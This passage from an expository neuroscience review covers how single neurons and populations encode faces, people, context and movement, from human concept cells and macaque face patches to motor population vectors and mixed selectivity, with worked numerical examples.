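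A neuron's average response can also look graded when its individual responses are all-or-none. Suppose a neuron fires ten impulses whenever a patient thinks of her grandmother and none otherwise. If a picture of the great-aunt reminds her of her grandmother on four trials out of ten, the average response to the great-aunt is four impulses. This could happen, because concept cells do fire when patients merely think of something. Single trials would distinguish the two cases, because a graded neuron would fire about four impulses on most trials, whereas one responding to reminders would fire ten on some and none on the rest.

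### Neurons for faces that look alike

Researchers had usually attributed a concept cell's several preferences to associations in the patient's memory. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* that some of these neurons respond to people who look alike.

In the main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and pressed a key whenever a photograph appeared twice in a row. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to certain celebrities. Of these, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, about 2.5 on average.

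The researchers then ran the same photographs through an artificial network that was trained to recognise faces and had no biographical information about the celebrities. They used the activity of the network's units to arrange the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For each neuron, they marked every photograph with the firing rate it had produced, smoothed the rates across the map, and looked for regions where the rate was higher than in 1,000 maps with shuffled responses. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred people fell within one region. These regions covered about 2% to 10% of the map.

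Cao and colleagues also found neurons that responded to a region of similar-looking photographs but not consistently to any one person. They call every neuron with such a region a feature neuron. Of the 417 feature neurons they counted, 104 were also selective for certain people.

People who look alike are often related in other ways too. Five patients rated how closely the celebrities were associated and how similar they looked, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. To separate the effects of looks and association, Cao and colleagues sorted 62 of the neurons that responded to several people. The people a neuron preferred were unusually similar only in looks for 16 neurons, only in associations for six, in both for 21 and in neither for 19. The researchers also found looks-only and associations-only neurons in another group's published recordings.

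Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that patients saw each photograph only once and that the criterion for a response was weak, so many responses could be false positives. They also find the regions on the maps arbitrary in shape, with many weak responses inside them and strong ones outside.

The first point matters more for the maps than for the choice of neurons, because ten photographs of each celebrity give ten trials per person. The criterion was indeed lenient. A neuron's responses first had to differ between the 50 people at the 5% significance level, which about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would do by chance. Its response to at least one person then had to exceed its average response by two standard deviations. With 50 people to choose from, random responses would meet that condition about two times in three. Chance could therefore account for only roughly a third of the 155 selective neurons.

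However, random responses should not predict how neurons respond to new pictures. Cao and colleagues showed patients unfamiliar and computer-generated faces, and the regions found with celebrity faces predicted which new ones would make a neuron fire. The patients had no memories of these faces, which also counts against explaining the responses by shared films or friendships. An unfamiliar face might still remind a patient of a similar-looking celebrity and so indirectly activate neurons that respond to that celebrity.

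Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that the neurons respond too late to be involved in perception, citing a delay of 438 milliseconds, but that was the delay for neurons that responded to a single person. Feature neurons with several preferred people responded after 264 milliseconds, and neurons whose preferred people were associated with each other responded after 387. Even 264 milliseconds is long after the first responses in visual cortex, so it leaves time for a reminder. But Cao and colleagues claim only that the feature neurons are an intermediate step between visual cortex and the neurons for individual people, and the order of the delays fits that claim.

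As a counterexample, Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, two actors who played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Mr. T and Lundgren look very different, so an association between them explains the response better than shared visual features. One neuron doesn't show that every neuron works this way, though Cao and colleagues also found some that seemed to follow associations.

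The group that found the feature neurons has extended the idea to objects. For *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, it recorded 1,204 neurons while 15 patients looked at pictures from 50 object categories. *A neural computational framework for face processing* connects two ways of coding faces. In the cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe, activity rises steadily as a face moves along certain directions in a space of features. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond instead to a limited region of that space. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* applies the same scheme to objects.

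Written names could help settle the dispute. If a neuron responds to several similar-looking people and to their written names, its response to the names must come from what the patient knows. A neuron that responds only to the faces is much more likely to be responding to visual features. In Rey and colleagues' 2020 recordings, 38% of the people or things that activated a neuron also did so through their written names.

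### The same person in two stories

In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes, which could help the animal keep similar memories apart. A person who has met her grandmother at a café and at a funeral also has to keep the two occasions apart, perhaps by using different neurons to represent her grandmother in each memory.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested whether human neurons do this by teaching nine patients short stories (*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, 2025). In each session they usually chose two people, at least one of whom had activated a neuron in an earlier screening, and wrote two stories about each. In five of the 21 sessions, the stories shared a place instead of a person. Every story gave a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu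 waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's colourful shirt. Patients went through all four stories, then saw a picture representing each story's time and had 12 seconds to tell the rest of the story aloud. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

Of 737 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 distinguished between the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories about the same person or place. The researchers could examine 22 of the 33 during recall. Only 16 still distinguished between the people or places, and the story did not significantly affect the response of any of the 22. The other neurons also did not start responding to a particular person in a particular story more often than expected by chance.

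A classifier that used all the neurons recorded in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time during learning. When it had to choose among all four stories, it was right 39% of the time. Identifying the person or place 84% of the time and then guessing between the two matching stories would have made it right 42% of the time, so the firing seems to have contained almost no information about which of the two stories it was.

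Patients saw the same picture of the person in both stories, which might have made the responses more alike during learning, but the result was the same during recall, when they saw only the picture for the time. A more important limit is that the patients already knew of the people in the stories. A neuron that has represented Jackie Chan for years might be more likely to keep its preference through a few invented stories than a neuron for someone the patient has just met.

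However, some experimenters have interpreted certain hippocampal neurons as an index to whole episodes. In their experiments, patients imagined unique episodes and later recalled them, and some hippocampal neurons were active both times. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiments compared learning and recall on only one trial, and that the neurons may have represented a person or object in the episode. To rule that out, the experimenters would have needed two episodes about the same person, as in the story experiment.

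### Separate neurons for the question and the picture

If a neuron for the grandmother doesn't indicate whether she is at the café or the funeral, something else must. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for neurons that might do this. The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, including some in the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex, which the story experiment did not cover.

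On each trial, patients read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", then saw two pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session used four pictures that had produced responses in a screening. The question served as the context, and the researchers measured how it changed firing while the pictures were on the screen.

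The picture affected the firing of 597 neurons, and the question affected the firing of 200. For example, one neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired for every picture if the question had been "Older?". Only 73 neurons were affected by both. One of these responded to a hamburger, and did so more strongly when the patient had to say which thing they had seen more recently. Fifty neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. One of them fired for a picture of a train only when the patient had to judge which image was brighter.

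The populations were mostly separate, but they overlapped more than expected by chance. If they had been independent, about 38 neurons would have belonged to both. The actual number was almost twice that. In the hippocampus, the question affected 21% of the neurons that responded to particular pictures and 7% of the others.

Overall, the question affected 12% of the neurons that responded to particular pictures, while the stories affected one of 33. These results don't conflict much, because if the true share were also 12% in the story experiment, a sample of 33 neurons would include one or no affected neurons about 8% of the time. The kind of context also differed, since the stories changed only the background to a person's appearance, while the questions changed what patients had to do with the picture. Patients may attend to different parts of a picture of a train when judging its brightness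 than when judging the train's size, which could change the response without involving memory of an episode.

Using separate neurons also avoids the yellow-Volkswagen problem, since the brain doesn't need a new group of neurons for every pairing of a person with a setting. The brain could then apply what it learns about a setting to new people. In Bausch and colleagues' recordings, a classifier was trained to identify the question from neurons' firing during some pictures. It was right 76% of the time with other pictures, compared with 20% by guessing.

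A brain that uses this arrangement still has to store which person goes with which setting. Bausch and colleagues found a possible mechanism in 40 pairs of neurons. When a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, a question neuron in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and continued afterwards, as we would expect if the task had strengthened a connection between the two neurons. The pairs came from only six sessions with four patients, and the effect was significant in three of the six.

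### Watching a whole film

Watching a film is closer to everyday vision than seeing a face by itself on a blank screen for one second. In *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, Gerken and colleagues recorded 2,286 neurons while 29 patients watched *500 Days of Summer*, an 83-minute romantic comedy. They labelled each frame according to which main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors, and whether there had just been a cut.

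The researchers counted a neuron as responsive to the character Summer if its firing increased when she came into view, and found 46 such neurons. They also trained an artificial network to detect from 1.6 seconds of firing whether she was on screen. It scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Summer is visible in about half the frames, so the network was right about 66% of the time. A simple weighted sum of the neurons' activity did about as well at detecting the characters.

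Leaving out the 46 responsive neurons hardly changed the classifier's score, while using only those neurons lowered it. They were still more informative than a random sample of 46 others, so the remaining neurons made up for weaker signals by being far more numerous. For cuts between camera angles, however, the classifier relied heavily on responsive neurons, and more than half the neurons in the parahippocampal cortex responded to the cuts.

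Neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, so a classifier can score well by recognising moments close to those it trained on. To avoid this, Gerken and colleagues left gaps of 32 seconds between the training and test sets. The score for Summer was then 0.31, compared with 0.99 when they divided the frames at random.

The result is weaker evidence against concept cells than it may seem. The paper's reviewers pointed out that a neuron could count as responsive to Summer even if it fired for every character, so responsive neurons were not necessarily selective. Neurons that fired less when she appeared counted as unresponsive, though a classifier could use them just as well. Characters also tend to appear in particular places and with particular people, so the classifier might have detected those instead of Summer. Gerken and colleagues accepted the first two points and plan to test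 both.

The patients also did not know the characters before the film. One reviewer contrasted this with a 2007 experiment by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, in which the responsive neurons accounted for all the information about pictures of famous people. A film starring the patients' favourite actors would be a fairer test.

The classifier combined neurons from 29 people and did worse with any one patient's neurons, so even if the information is widely spread, no single brain had access to all of it. Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) have since released the recordings in *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons*, so other researchers can try stricter definitions of a selective response.

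### Overlapping preferences

A sparse distributed code can account for all four sets of results if each neuron responds to a small region in a space of meanings, and the regions overlap. Different photographs of the grandmother would activate the same neurons, which would respond more weakly to pictures of less closely related people. Other neurons would represent the place where she is or the question the patient has to answer. A classifier could find useful information in many weakly responding neurons, as it did with the film. Some neurons may instead respond to regions in a space of appearances, most plausibly at an earlier stage.

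A local code can explain much of this too, because Page's definition allows weaker responses to similar people. A localist could also place the feature neurons at an earlier stage, before the cells for individual people. Neurons that respond about equally to two people are harder for a local code to explain. A localist might say that such a neuron represents an event involving both people, but then its firing could not indicate which of them was present.

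## How neurons in monkey visual cortex encode faces

Most of the human recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, where neurons respond after other areas have probably identified the face. Researchers study those earlier areas in macaques because macaques have regions specialised for faces and researchers can choose where to place the electrodes.

### Selective for faces, but not for one face

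Around 1970, Charles Gross and colleagues found a neuron in the inferior temporal cortex that responded much more strongly to the silhouette of a monkey's hand than to simple shapes. They later found others that preferred faces. These discoveries made Konorski's gnostic units look more plausible. However, a neuron selective for faces as a class may not be selective for any one face.

Suppose a neuron fires at 50 impulses per second for every face and at 5 for everything else. It is selective for faces, but its firing gives no information about whose face is shown. A second neuron fires at 70 for the grandmother, 50 for the great-aunt and 30 for the neighbour. Its average for the three faces is also 50, so a test that only compares average responses to faces and other objects can't distinguish the two neurons. Such a test could also miss a grandmother cell. If a neuron fired at 50 for the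 grandmother and 5 for everyone and everything else, its average over 20 faces including hers would be 7.25, hardly more than its response to a chair.

### Graded responses to many faces

In 1995, Rolls and Martin Tovée measured how 14 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex responded to 23 faces and 45 other pictures. The average sparseness of a neuron across the pictures was 0.65, or 0.33 after subtracting its spontaneous firing. A neuron that responded to only one of the 68 pictures would have scored about 0.015. A typical neuron fired fastest for three faces in profile, more slowly for some other faces, and at about its spontaneous rate for most of the remaining pictures.

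Rolls also calculated how much information the neurons' firing carried about which face a monkey was seeing. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The neuron that responded most strongly to profiles provided 2.2 bits about the face that excited it most, but only 0.55 bits on average. Some of this information came from weak responses, because a firing rate well below the neuron's average meant that the monkey was probably not seeing one of the faces that excited it most.

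Each neuron provided about 0.34 bits of information on average, and the total grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons until it approached the 4.32-bit limit. Each additional bit doubles the number of faces that a population can distinguish, so this number grew roughly exponentially with the number of neurons. Rolls takes this as a sign of a distributed code, since in a local code each new neuron adds only one more face.

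With only 20 faces, however, a local code would produce a similar curve. A neuron that fired for one of the 20 faces and no others would provide 0.29 bits, and ten such neurons, each firing for a different face, would provide 2.66 bits, nearly ten times as much. The responses of the individual neurons are better evidence for a distributed code, because each neuron distinguished among many faces.

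At least ten times as many neurons responded to none of the 68 pictures. Rolls accepts that some of them might be grandmother cells, but notes that cortical neurons usually fire a little even without a stimulus, so an electrode can detect them. His group tested such neurons with many different pictures and objects and never found one that responded to only one thing. This makes it less likely that very selective cells are common but silent, though no experiment can show a monkey everything it knows. The graded responses are also compatible with Page's definition of a local code.

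### Faces as points in a space

Brain imaging of macaques shows several small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other things. The anterior medial patch, or AM, appears to be the last stage of face processing in the inferior temporal cortex. In 2010, Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao found that some neurons there responded to the faces of only a few individuals, whichever way those faces were turned. These neurons seemed the best candidates in visual cortex for cells that each represent one person.

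Chang and Tsao (2017) tested that idea in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. To describe faces with numbers, they marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs, including some around the eyes and mouth. The positions of the points gave the shape of the face. They then warped every photograph so that its points moved to the average positions. The remaining differences, such as skin tone, gave what they called the face's appearance. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the 25 directions in which shape varied most and the 25 in which appearance varied most. Each face thus became a point with 50 coordinates, with the average face at zero.

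The researchers made 2,000 new faces by choosing coordinates at random, and recorded the responses of 205 neurons in two monkeys, 99 of them in AM and 106 in patches at an earlier stage. They found that a neuron's firing rate approximately followed a simple formula:

rate = c₀ + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀

Here f₁ to f₅₀ are the coordinates of the face, c₁ to c₅₀ are the neuron's weights, and c₀ is its response to the average face. The weights define a direction in the space, called the neuron's axis. The rate depends only on how far along this axis the face lies. Neurons in the earlier patches gave more weight to shape, and those in AM to appearance.

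Suppose there are only two features and a neuron has weights (2, 1). It fires at 10 impulses per second for the average face. A face at (1, 0) adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 to the rate, and a face at (0, 2) adds 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The neuron fires at 12 for both, and for every other face on the line through them, so its firing can't identify either one. A second neuron with the same baseline and weights (1, −1) fires at 11 for the first face and 8 for the second. The two neurons' rates give two equations, which only one pair of coordinates can solve.

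Recovering a face's coordinates on all 50 features requires at least 50 neurons with different axes, and more in practice because firing is noisy. Chang and Tsao used the responses to 1,999 of the faces to find the best linear formula for converting firing rates back into coordinates, then applied it to the remaining face. The reconstructions from all 205 neurons looked very much like the faces the monkeys had seen. By comparing coordinates, the researchers could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

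### Sparse cells that do not identify a person

A successful reconstruction doesn't rule out cells for particular faces, since a population of such cells could also carry enough information. So Chang and Tsao compared two models of how a single neuron responds to faces. In the axis model, a neuron's response doesn't change when a face moves at right angles to the neuron's axis. In the rival model, each neuron has one preferred face, and its response falls as a face moves away from that point in any direction. For 32 neurons, the axis model explained 57% of the variation in responses to new faces and the preferred-face model 42%. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 71%.

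The researchers also designed faces for individual neurons while recording from them. They worked out each neuron's axis, then showed the monkey a set of faces that looked very different from one another but lay at the same point along that axis. In 22 neurons, moving a face at right angles to the axis changed the response only 8.5% as much, on average, as moving it along the axis.

The same was true of the neurons that had seemed to respond to only a few people. Their firing rose steeply towards one end of the axis, so most faces produced almost no response. For example, suppose the neuron with weights (2, 1) fires only if the weighted sum is above 5. In a small set of test faces, it might respond only to the face at (2, 2), which gives 6, and so look like a cell for that person. But it would fire just as fast for a very different face at (3, 0), which also gives 6. This explains why some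 sparse AM neurons respond to several people who don't look alike.

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* found less evidence that these neurons combine features from across the face. The study used realistic pictures of macaques with eyes, mouths, heads and bodies swapped between individuals. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mostly to single local features and hardly at all to particular combinations. Most of Chang and Tsao's 50 dimensions changed several parts of the face at once, so the studies disagree about what the neurons respond to. But a neuron that responds mainly to the eyes is no better at identifying one individual than one whose axis combines several features, since many individuals could have similar eyes.

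### Did the experiment test the right faces?

Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for specific individuals. Bowers replied that their experiment couldn't test the grandmother-cell hypothesis because the hypothesis concerns only familiar faces, and the monkeys had never met the people in the pictures.

How the researchers chose neurons strengthens this objection. They first showed each neuron 16 faces and 80 other objects, and continued only with neurons that preferred faces. A neuron that responded only to one familiar monkey would probably have failed this test.

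In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) argued that the idea of one neuron per face was a straw man, since researchers had long ago proposed that populations of neurons identify faces. They also questioned whether decoding faces from neurons shows that the brain uses those neurons to recognise them. Electrically stimulating face patches distorts how faces look to monkeys and has little effect on how other objects look, so the patches probably matter for face perception. But this effect doesn't show that later neurons recover 50 coordinates from the patches' activity.

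Another possible reply is that cells for individuals lie further along the pathway. The psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young proposed in 1986 that the brain first analyses what a face looks like and then activates a "face recognition unit" if the face is familiar. AM might do the first step and another area the second.

In *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*, Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021) found a candidate for that second area. They recorded from 98 neurons in a face patch in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, and from 130 neurons in AM. They tested every neuron they encountered, which avoided the problem with Chang and Tsao's selection. They showed the animals 205 pictures, including 145 faces, among them 30 of people and 12 of monkeys that the animals knew personally.

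The temporal-pole neurons responded more than three times as strongly to familiar monkeys as to unfamiliar ones, while AM neurons responded about equally to both. The temporal-pole neurons did not show the same preference for familiar people. Their combined responses also distinguished individual monkeys, but only familiar ones. This distinction emerged about as early as in AM, and much earlier than concept cells respond in humans. The neurons responded almost as strongly to the inner part of a face as to the whole face, but only weakly to eyes, noses or mouths shown separately.

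One neuron responded to a single familiar monkey out of all 145 faces. This response is closer to what Bowers predicts than anything in Chang and Tsao's data, and the neuron is in an area that responds early enough to take part in recognition. But another neuron responded to several familiar monkeys, and the population contained both very selective and broadly tuned cells. Landi and colleagues concluded that a population of neurons represents each familiar individual.

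The very selective neuron could be a grandmother cell, or its response could rise steeply along an axis, with only one of the 12 familiar monkeys far enough along it to make the neuron respond. To tell which, researchers would have to show the monkey other faces at the same point on the supposed axis. If those faces were newly made, the monkey would first have to become familiar with them.

### What happens when a face becomes familiar

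She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, disputed Landi and colleagues' main result. Landi's monkeys had seen every picture, even the "unfamiliar" ones, thousands of times, so the experiment compared animals they had met with animals they knew only from pictures. She and colleagues used pictures their own monkeys had never seen, and found that neurons in AM, the temporal pole and a third patch in the perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, responded more strongly to these than to familiar faces. Their extended data also include a reanalysis in which a small fraction of the neurons accounted for most of the average response to familiar monkeys that Landi and colleagues had reported.

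In a second experiment, She and colleagues mixed 36 familiar monkey faces with 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and this time the familiar faces produced stronger responses. They suspect the familiar faces were more surprising because they were rarer. If so, a neuron's average response to familiar faces is a poor measure of memory, since it depends on what else the experimenter shows.

The second experiment also answers part of Bowers's objection, because it tested the axis code with faces the monkeys knew. Neurons' responses to the 36 familiar faces fit an axis as well as their responses to 36 unfamiliar ones did. A neuron's axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces were similar at first, but they diverged after about 105 milliseconds in AM and somewhat later in the perirhinal patch. A formula that recovered the features of both kinds of face from early responses failed to recover those of familiar faces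 from later responses. The axes changed much less in the temporal pole.

A familiar face could therefore produce a strong response even if it lay near the middle of the neuron's axis for unfamiliar faces. Chang and Tsao's experiment could not have revealed this. But the result doesn't suggest that each neuron switches to a single familiar face. The evidence for a new axis is weaker than the evidence for the original one, because the researchers fitted it to only 36 faces using 20 features. With that many features, an axis could partly fit even a neuron that responds to only one of the faces.

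She and colleagues speculate that the new code helps the brain restore a familiar face from an incomplete view, as an associative memory does. With an exactly linear code, such a network could store only about as many faces as the code has features. Small distortions would make the stored patterns less alike, so the limit could grow with the number of neurons. The late change in AM persisted when the researchers silenced the perirhinal patch with a drug, so it doesn't seem to come from there.

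### A code that switches within a tenth of a second

The code also changes when monkeys see unfamiliar faces. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each picture using features from AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify photographs, and calculated each neuron's axis in successive 20-millisecond windows.

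Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the neurons used similar axes for faces and for other objects. These axes pointed towards the faces, so a picture that looked more like a face produced a stronger response. At around 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed abruptly, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the neurons in a middle face patch, the face axis reversed direction along the main features that separate faces from objects. The neurons also became sensitive to finer differences between faces.

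In the two-feature example, the weights might change from (2, 1) to (−2, 1). The neuron would first fire at 12 for both the face at (1, 0) and the face at (0, 2), then at 8 for the first and 12 for the second. The same firing rate can therefore correspond to different faces 40 milliseconds apart. When Shi and colleagues trained a decoder on the early responses and applied it to the late ones, or vice versa, it could not reconstruct the faces at all.

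With only a few neurons, the decoder identified faces better from the early responses than from the late ones, but with many neurons it did better from the late responses. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to distinguishing between faces. The late code spreads the details across more dimensions, so reading it takes more neurons. Chang and Tsao had averaged firing between 50 and 300 milliseconds, which mixes the two codes. Their single axis is therefore a useful summary of a neuron's response, but the neuron's tuning changes during that response.

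### Slopes and peaks

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used a search algorithm to select test images from two artificial networks, one of which tends to produce textures and the other realistic objects. Each network generated a set of images, the researchers measured how strongly a site in a monkey's visual cortex responded, and the algorithm used the results to select the next set.

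In the primary visual cortex, the search raised the firing rate in all ten sessions with textures and in none with objects. In the posterior inferior temporal cortex, it succeeded in 67 of 106 sessions with textures and 65 of 106 with objects. Sites in this area responded more strongly to the textures between 50 and 90 milliseconds, and to the objects from 110 milliseconds onwards. So responses also change with time outside the face patches, though this experiment doesn't show whether the cause is the same.

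The two searches often produced pictures that looked unrelated but shared a small detail. At one site, one network generated a brown curved surface and the other a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve. An experimenter who had shown only ordinary photographs might have called this a bird neuron. In John's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* (2026), Wang warns that labels like "cat neuron" or "face neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

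Wang and Ponce also found that the shape of a tuning curve depends on where the test pictures lie. A bell-shaped curve looks like a slope if all the test pictures fall on one side of its peak. After a successful search, they varied the best picture in different directions. Of the 342 directions that affected firing, 52% gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady slope. After unsuccessful searches, 25% of 103 curves were bell-shaped and 36% were slopes.

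Chang and Tsao's neurons may therefore have preferred faces outside the tested range. If a neuron's preferred face is 10 units away, moving one unit towards it reduces the distance to 9, while moving one unit sideways increases it only to about 10.05. The response would then slope in one direction and be almost flat in the other, as in the axis model. Chang and Tsao compared their neurons with simulated ones whose preferred faces were twice as far from the average face as real faces typically are, and the real neurons had flatter responses. Any preferred face would have to be even further out, where hardly any real faces lie, so it would not be the face of anyone the monkey knew.

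## Neurons that mix several variables, and how few neurons a behaviour needs

Neurons that control a monkey's arm respond to the direction of a movement much as neurons in the face patches respond to the features of a face. Each neuron's firing rate rises along one axis and carries little information about anything else. In the 1980s, these motor neurons provided one of the first worked examples of how a population of neurons can specify something precisely even though no single neuron does.

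### Neurons that vote for a direction

Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the arm area of the motor cortex while monkeys reached in different directions. A typical neuron fired fastest for one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly the further a reach turned away from it. The tuning was so broad that most neurons changed their firing for most reaches, yet monkeys can aim very precisely. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, treated each neuron as casting a vote for its preferred direction:

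P = Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) uᵢ

Here the sum, P, is the population vector, rᵢ is neuron i's firing rate during the movement, bᵢ is its average rate over all directions, and uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that points in its preferred direction. A neuron that fires above its average shifts P towards its preferred direction, and one that fires below its average shifts P away from it.

Four neurons are enough for a two-dimensional example. Their preferred directions are right, up, left and down, and each fires at 20 + 10 × cos(angle) impulses per second, where the angle is between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. The monkey reaches to the right, 30° above horizontal.

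| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | +8.7 |
| Up | 25.0 | +5.0 |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 |

The right and left neurons together contribute 17.3 to the right, because a negative vote for left counts as a vote for right. The other two contribute 10 upwards. An arrow that goes 17.3 across and 10 up points 30° above the horizontal. The "right" neuron alone could not have specified this direction, since it would also fire at 28.7 for a reach 30° below the horizontal.

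If the "down" neuron died, the arrow would point only 16° upwards, but in a large population the loss of one neuron has little effect. *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), a follow-up study of 475 neurons, found that the population vector pointed in the direction of the reach well before the arm moved. The method needs evenly spread preferred directions. For example, adding a second "right" neuron to the example above would lower the arrow to 21°.

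The population vector also works with few neurons if the animal can see the result, because the animal can then correct the formula's errors. University of Washington's *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* summarises a 2002 experiment by Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz, who used about 18 cells to let an animal reach targets in a three-dimensional virtual environment.

This work removed a reason for believing in the grandmother-cell hypothesis, the intuition that precise behaviour requires precisely tuned neurons. It did not refute any serious version of the hypothesis, because nobody had proposed a dedicated neuron for every possible direction.

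### Why a neuron might respond to a combination

In this scheme each motor neuron responds to one variable, direction. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and holding things in mind, respond to several variables at once, such as which object the monkey saw, when it saw the object and what it has to do next. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The mixing is linear if the effects add up, so that a certain object always raises the firing rate by 5 and a certain task always raises it by 3. It is nonlinear if the effect of the object depends on the task.

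Nonlinear mixing solves a problem that simple receiving neurons have with dense codes. Suppose a player must press a button when exactly one of two lamps is on. Let a be 1 if the first lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and let b do the same for the second lamp. A receiving neuron that fires when a weighted sum of a and b is high enough can't implement this rule, because if either lamp alone makes it fire, it also fires when both are on.

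One more input solves the problem. If another neuron fires only when both lamps are on, its activity is the product ab, and the receiving neuron can compute

a + b − 2ab

This is 0 when both lamps are off, 1 when either is on alone, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on. Any threshold between 0 and 1 now gives the right answer. With different weights, a neuron that fired only when the first lamp was on and the second was off would work as well as one that computes the product.

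This game has 16 possible rules, because each of the four situations can call for pressing or not pressing. A receiving neuron can follow 14 of them using a and b alone, all except "exactly one lamp" and its opposite. If it also receives the product of a and b, it can follow all 16 and switch between them by changing only its own connection strengths.

However, a local code would also allow all 16 rules. With four neurons, each reserved for one of the four situations, a receiving neuron could connect to whichever situations call for a press. The number of these yellow-Volkswagen cells would double with every additional lamp, reaching 1,024 for ten lamps. But even with mixed neurons, a receiving neuron needs at least 1,023 inputs to be able to follow every possible rule for 1,024 situations, whatever those inputs respond to. A distributed code therefore saves neurons only if the animal can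 do without most of the rules, which seems likely.

### The monkeys' memory task

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects in sequence and had to remember them and their order. In one version of the task, the monkey then saw a second sequence and indicated whether it matched the first. In the other, it picked the two objects, in the right order, from a display of three. Each session used four objects, which gave 12 possible sequences, or 24 conditions across the two versions of the task.

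Many neurons responded to combinations of objects, order and task in ways that looked disorderly. Rigotti and colleagues found that the population still carried information about each of these aspects after they removed each neuron's overall preference for that aspect. To see how this is possible, suppose a neuron fires at a rate of 10 for an apple in the first task and for a pear in the second, and at 0 for the other two combinations. Its average rate is 5 in both tasks, so it appears to carry no information about the task. But if the rest of the population identifies the object as an apple, this neuron's rate shows which task the monkey is doing.

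Rigotti and colleagues then measured the dimensionality of the population's activity, roughly the number of independent ways in which it varied across conditions. They estimated how many of the possible ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a weighted sum with a threshold could reproduce. With 24 conditions there are 2²⁴ divisions, or about 16.8 million, and the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number that can be reproduced, so its maximum is 24. For the two lamps, it would be log₂ 14, or 3.8, without the product neuron and 4 with it. If the prefrontal neurons had responded only to separate variables, or added up their effects, the activity could have varied in at most seven independent ways: three for the first object, three for the second and one for the task. The estimated dimensionality was much higher, close to the maximum.

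When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell sharply. The objects they had seen could still be decoded from the activity on those trials, so the monkeys had apparently not just forgotten them or stopped looking, but the nonlinear mixing had weakened. This is the best evidence in the study that mixing matters to behaviour, though it is only a correlation. Some other lapse could have both disturbed the mixing and caused the mistake.

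Twenty-four neurons, each responding only to its own condition, would also reach the maximum dimensionality, so high dimensionality alone isn't evidence against a local code. The evidence for a distributed code is that the recorded neurons each responded to many conditions, in varied proportions.

It is also unclear how common strong mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in monkeys' prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in the prefrontal area. But a little nonlinear mixing may be enough. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice running through a virtual maze had to remember one visual cue and compare it with another to know which way to turn. As in the problem of the two lamps, neither cue alone gives the answer. Some neurons in the back part of the cortex fired on only one type of trial,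 and a relatively small number of these cells accurately represented where the reward was. Such a cell is close to a local code for a combination and is also a textbook case of nonlinear mixed selectivity, so the two ideas overlap more than the usual contrast between specialists and generalists suggests.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that, besides adding flexibility, mixed codes make signals more resistant to noise, whatever the task. If so, neurons should mix variables even when behaviour doesn't depend on the combination. The study tests this with recordings from monkeys' parietal cortex during a task with two unrelated features.

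### Mixed responses across the mouse cortex

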